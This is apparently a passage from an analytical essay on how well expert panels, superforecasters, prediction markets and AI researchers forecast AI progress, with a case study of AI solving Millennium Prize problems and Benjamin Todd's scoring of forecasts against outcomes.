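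LEAP does not appear to have published accuracy scores for its three groups yet. The clearest early result is an underestimate on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. According to a comment under the post, the test had only 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The 14% forecast therefore amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2's score to five.

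### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the survey.

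| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Top tenth of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 44.5% or more |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 65% or more |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 95% or more |

LEAP describes the forecasts of superforecasters, the public and all four kinds of expert as largely similar, so the medians in the table roughly represent every group. Neither a strong forecasting record nor knowledge of AI seems to have made much difference to the forecasts.

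The experts' median forecasts are close to what the history of the prize would suggest without any AI. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, which, if it continued, would give about a 9% chance of at least one more solution by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. A rate based on a single success is very uncertain, and the experts may not have reasoned this way. But their forecasts up to 2030 were no higher than they would be if mathematics continued at its old pace and AI helped with whatever was solved.

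Panelists with high forecasts often mentioned Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that he expected a result within a year to 18 months. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Many panelists with low forecasts thought the problems needed new concepts and doubted that current AI could produce them. One skeptical expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

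Some forecasts were low because of the delay in awarding the prize rather than doubts about the mathematics. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize, and it took more than seven years to award the one for the Poincaré conjecture. Several panelists considered Yes almost impossible by 2027 or 2030 for this reason alone. Someone who gave AI a 30% chance of a solution by 2027, and the institute a one-in-three chance of recognising it in time, would have forecast 10%.

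### What the crowds said at about the same time

We found no market price from the weeks of the survey. The closest substitutes are Manifold prices from a few weeks or months earlier and a Metaculus forecast. The last column gives the Brier score if AI's results in 2026 count as a solution, regardless of the question's detailed rules.

| Forecast | Date | Deadline | Probability | What the question requires | Brier score |
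|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP median expert | Aug–Sept 2025 | End of 2027 | 10% | AI solution or substantial help | 0.81 |
| Manifold | April 2025 | End of 2027 or 2028 | 24% | AI solution, not just computer assistance | 0.58 |
| LEAP median expert | Aug–Sept 2025 | End of 2030 | 20% | AI solution or substantial help | 0.64 |
| Manifold, yes-or-no market | July 2025 | End of 2029 | 31% | Accepted proof by a single AI system | 0.48 |
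| Manifold, first market on the year | July 2025 | End of 2029 | 55% | Accepted proof by an AI system | 0.20 |
| Manifold, second market on the year | July 2025 | End of 2029 | 31% | Accepted proof by an AI system | 0.48 |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | End of 2029 | 27.8% | Independent AI, peer-reviewed paper | 0.52 |

All the crowd forecasts were higher than LEAP's for a similar deadline, even though their questions were harder to satisfy. The first Manifold price comes from *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, whose title gives a deadline of the end of 2028, although the market closes a year earlier. If traders went by the title and the chance was the same each year, 24% by the end of 2028 corresponds to about 18% by the end of 2027, still above the experts' 10%. In May 2026, a later copy of the market with the same title was at 27%.

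However, the prices don't show that traders were more optimistic than the experts. In April 2025, a trader who agreed with the experts' 10% and could earn 6.5% a year on other bets would have had no reason to bet No at 24%, because that bet wouldn't pay out until the end of 2027. Someone who agreed with the experts' 20% would also have stayed out of Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, at 31%, if other bets paid only about 3% a year.

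The prices were also inconsistent. Two Manifold markets, each with about 50 traders, covered the year in which AI would solve one of the problems, and their titles differed only in capital letters. On the same day in July, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029, and *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave them 31%. Their Brier scores were 0.20 and 0.48, so citing only the first would overstate how well the crowd foresaw the result.

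Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is better evidence of what people believed, because its users had no money tied up. But only 16 people had answered, with a median date of July 2036. A straight line between LEAP's figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2038, so the two groups' longer-term forecasts were close.

### AI's two solutions in 2026

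On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million in computing and electricity. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute specialist knowledge of the subject. The proof shows that the equations can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

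On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released 17 million lines in the formal language Lean instead of a paper. The next day independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

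According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This sounds like substantial help, but Metaculus requires the AI to work independently, and it would be hard to describe Claude's role that way. OpenAI's agents come much closer to meeting that requirement. Metaculus also requires a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, and the Riemann proof has no paper.

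LEAP's rules require a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If people found it with the help of AI, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it alone. Without such a report by the deadline, the answer is No. Because the rules require a report rather than a prize, the question could settle as Yes well before the two-year wait ends. The prizes were still unclaimed on 3 December 2026, and OpenAI has said it will not seek one.

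The experts' 10% forecast for 2027 could therefore score very well, with a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.81 if the institute stays silent until the end of that year. By 2030 there will have been time for both a report and a prize, so the 20% forecast will probably score 0.64. It is not confirmed whether the Manifold markets have settled.

Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists real-money contracts that pay only if the Clay Institute announces an award, whether or not AI was involved. In June 2026 the prices were 3% for an award before 2027, 13% before 2028 and 38% before 2030. Because of the two-year wait after publication, an award before 2028 would need a solution published by the end of 2025, so 13% looks far too high. A trader who was certain of No and could earn 5% a year elsewhere should have been willing to bet against a pre-2028 award at any price above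 about 7%.

The contract also excludes counterexamples and disproofs, which might rule out OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The Clay Institute's statement of the problem accepts either a proof or a disproof.

Low forecasts have sometimes been right on this subject. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) required a solution before July 2025 to resolve Yes. Its 87 forecasters finished at 0.1%, and the question resolved No. A forecaster who had given 31% for that earlier deadline would have had a Brier score of 0.10, compared with almost zero for the crowd.

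Another Metaculus question, posted by isinlor (2020), asks whether AI will solve the next of the problems, regardless of when. The forecast in November 2025 was 38%, so even after that summer's olympiad results, forecasters thought people would probably solve it.

### The dates AI researchers gave

AI researchers expected a much longer wait. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of this kind, some 28 years too late (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

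If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and 13% by the end of 2030, not far below LEAP's 10% and 20%. The gap between 2054 and LEAP's 2038 looks much bigger than the gap between the probabilities.

The two surveys also differ in timing and question wording, which have nothing to do with foresight. LEAP's panelists answered after AI had reached a gold-medal score at the olympiad, and their question counted substantial help from AI as well as a full solution. Murphy and colleagues add that earlier surveys of AI researchers, including those by AI Impacts, paid people for taking part, not for accuracy.

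### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared his own March 2025 forecasts of AI progress with what had happened. He did the same for forecasts from LEAP, the AI Impacts survey, the scenario *AI 2027* and public statements by the heads of AI companies. He had joined LEAP's panel in August 2025. The table below gives the main figures, with one row added from Murphy and colleagues for FrontierMath in 2030.

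| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Median expert: 75%; public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
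| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027 | Todd: 7% | Solved in September 2026 |

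Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

His subtitle lists superforecasters, AI researchers, AI company heads and himself, but no market. In early 2026, Manifold's traders made the same kind of mistake about FrontierMath as the panels did, because they thought a high score on its hardest problems was unlikely.

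Todd doesn't compare the revenue forecasts with market prices, so they don't show whether traders predicted the growth any better than the panels did. A fair comparison would need a market contract on the same companies and the same measure of revenue. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is well above the revenue for the past year. Todd's own median forecast is revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and this is the forecast he thinks may prove too high.

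### Whether the ranking holds up

Most of Todd's examples are mathematics and programming tests and the revenue of the companies that did best, all areas where AI moved unusually fast. He mentions that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far, but he gives this little weight in his summary.

One of the apparent misses may be due to the starting figure that forecasters were given. Murphy and colleagues explain that LEAP's panelists were told that AI assisted about 2% of work hours in late 2024, so those who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 expected the share to double. The study behind the 2% figure later revised its estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the share rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, it grew by about 40%, and their forecast was too low only because they started from the wrong number. The AI Digest survey had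 a similar problem with its starting figure for revenue.

On several questions, experts and superforecasters gave forecasts too similar to show which group is more accurate. Their answers were similar on the Millennium Prize Problems, and their medians were almost identical on the length of software tasks. On FrontierMath, experts were closer than the public. The question asks for the best score so far, so the result for 2030 can't fall below the 94% already reached. The median expert forecast is therefore at least 19 points too low, and the public's is at least 44 points too low.

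The groups rank differently in other records. *Assessing near term accuracy* reports that in the XPT, superforecasters matched experts overall and both beat the public. Superforecasters also do not always expect less from AI. In LEAP, they predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts said 25% and the public 15%. The public gave the highest probability of "rapid" progress by 2030, at 26%, compared with 23% for experts and 14% for superforecasters.

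The misses are also related. Todd traces his own to two errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that goes from 2% to 4% in a given time would go from 10% to 20% in the same time, not from 10% to 12%. Both errors affect every benchmark, so five low forecasts may reflect only one or two misjudgements.

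A period of fast progress can make optimists look more accurate than better forecasters. Suppose AI has an even chance of progressing quickly or slowly, and ten milestones all happen if it is quick and none if it is slow. A forecaster who knows this gives each milestone 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way (lower is better). An optimist who gives each 90% scores 0.01 in the fast case and 0.81 in the slow one, for an average of 0.41. After a fast period, the optimist has the better score on all ten milestones despite having the worse average. Scoring only milestones that happened would favor optimists even more.

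Todd's verdict on company leaders is the hardest to check, because they rarely give probabilities or say what would prove them wrong. Hassabis's remark fits the rule of thumb. He expected a solution in 12 to 18 months, and one came after about 20, though from a rival company. Other predictions were less accurate. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small unsigned site AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 12 prominent predictions. Five had settled by August 2026, and only the one about olympiad gold came true. The four misses included predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

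The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, which probably makes the leaders look worse than they are. But Todd's rule is lenient, since something promised in six months can take three times as long and still fit it. A bet on the same forecast would lose if the contract had a six-month deadline.

Forecasts about jobs may be a harder test for AI company leaders than forecasts about benchmarks have been. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030.
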